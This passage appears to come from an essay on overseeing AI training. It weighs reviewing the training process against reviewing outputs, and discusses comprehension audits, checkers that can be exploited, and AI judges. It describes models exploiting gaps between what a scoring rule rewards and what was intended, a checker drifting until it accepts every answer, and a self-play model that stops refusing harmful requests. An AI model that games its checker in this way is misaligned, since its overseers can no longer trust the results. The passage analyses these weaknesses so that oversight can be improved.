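The main argument for supervising the training process is that people can check and control it without reading every output. The process has far fewer parts than outputs. One person can read a scoring rule, the proposer's instructions and the list of banned packages in an afternoon, but nobody can read eight million proofs. People can also stop a run or go back to an earlier copy of the model without understanding every answer it gave.

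*Comprehension Audits* adds that the volume of AI work may overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for experts. It proposes that independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as a change to the way a model trains, and question the team responsible to test their understanding. The team must explain the work without AI assistance, and at least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. If the team fails, releases that depend on the work stop until the team has fixed the problem.

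The proposed standard requires teams to thoroughly understand their design, their code and the process they followed, but it does not require them to explain why the model behaves as it does beyond what the industry generally knows. A team could therefore pass an audit of a self-play run without knowing why the model had stopped refusing harmful requests.

The opposing argument is that supervising the process only moves the problem into the checker. A reviewer can read every line of a scoring rule and still miss a gap between what it rewards and what its designers intended, while training generates millions of answers that could exploit that gap.

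If the checker is a model, there is no rule for people to read, so they have to test it on cases with known answers. Those tests may not be enough. Yang and colleagues warn that a checker can do well on a fixed test and still fail once another model trains against it. They describe a system called SPELL. If its checker learned only from its own majority votes, it could drift until it marked every answer correct. SPELL's developers limited the drift by testing changes to the checker on questions that a simple rule could mark.

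Having people judge the checker instead of the work is still worthwhile if the checker is easier to judge, as Lean can be when it verifies a difficult proof. A survey by Yu and colleagues found that self-play research clusters in fields where software can verify the answers.

An AI judge of medical advice offers much less of an advantage. Checking its verdict on an unusual patient requires roughly the same knowledge as assessing the advice directly. The judge can save experts a great deal of time by applying their standards to thousands of similar patients, but they cannot confirm its verdict on a case they could not have judged themselves.
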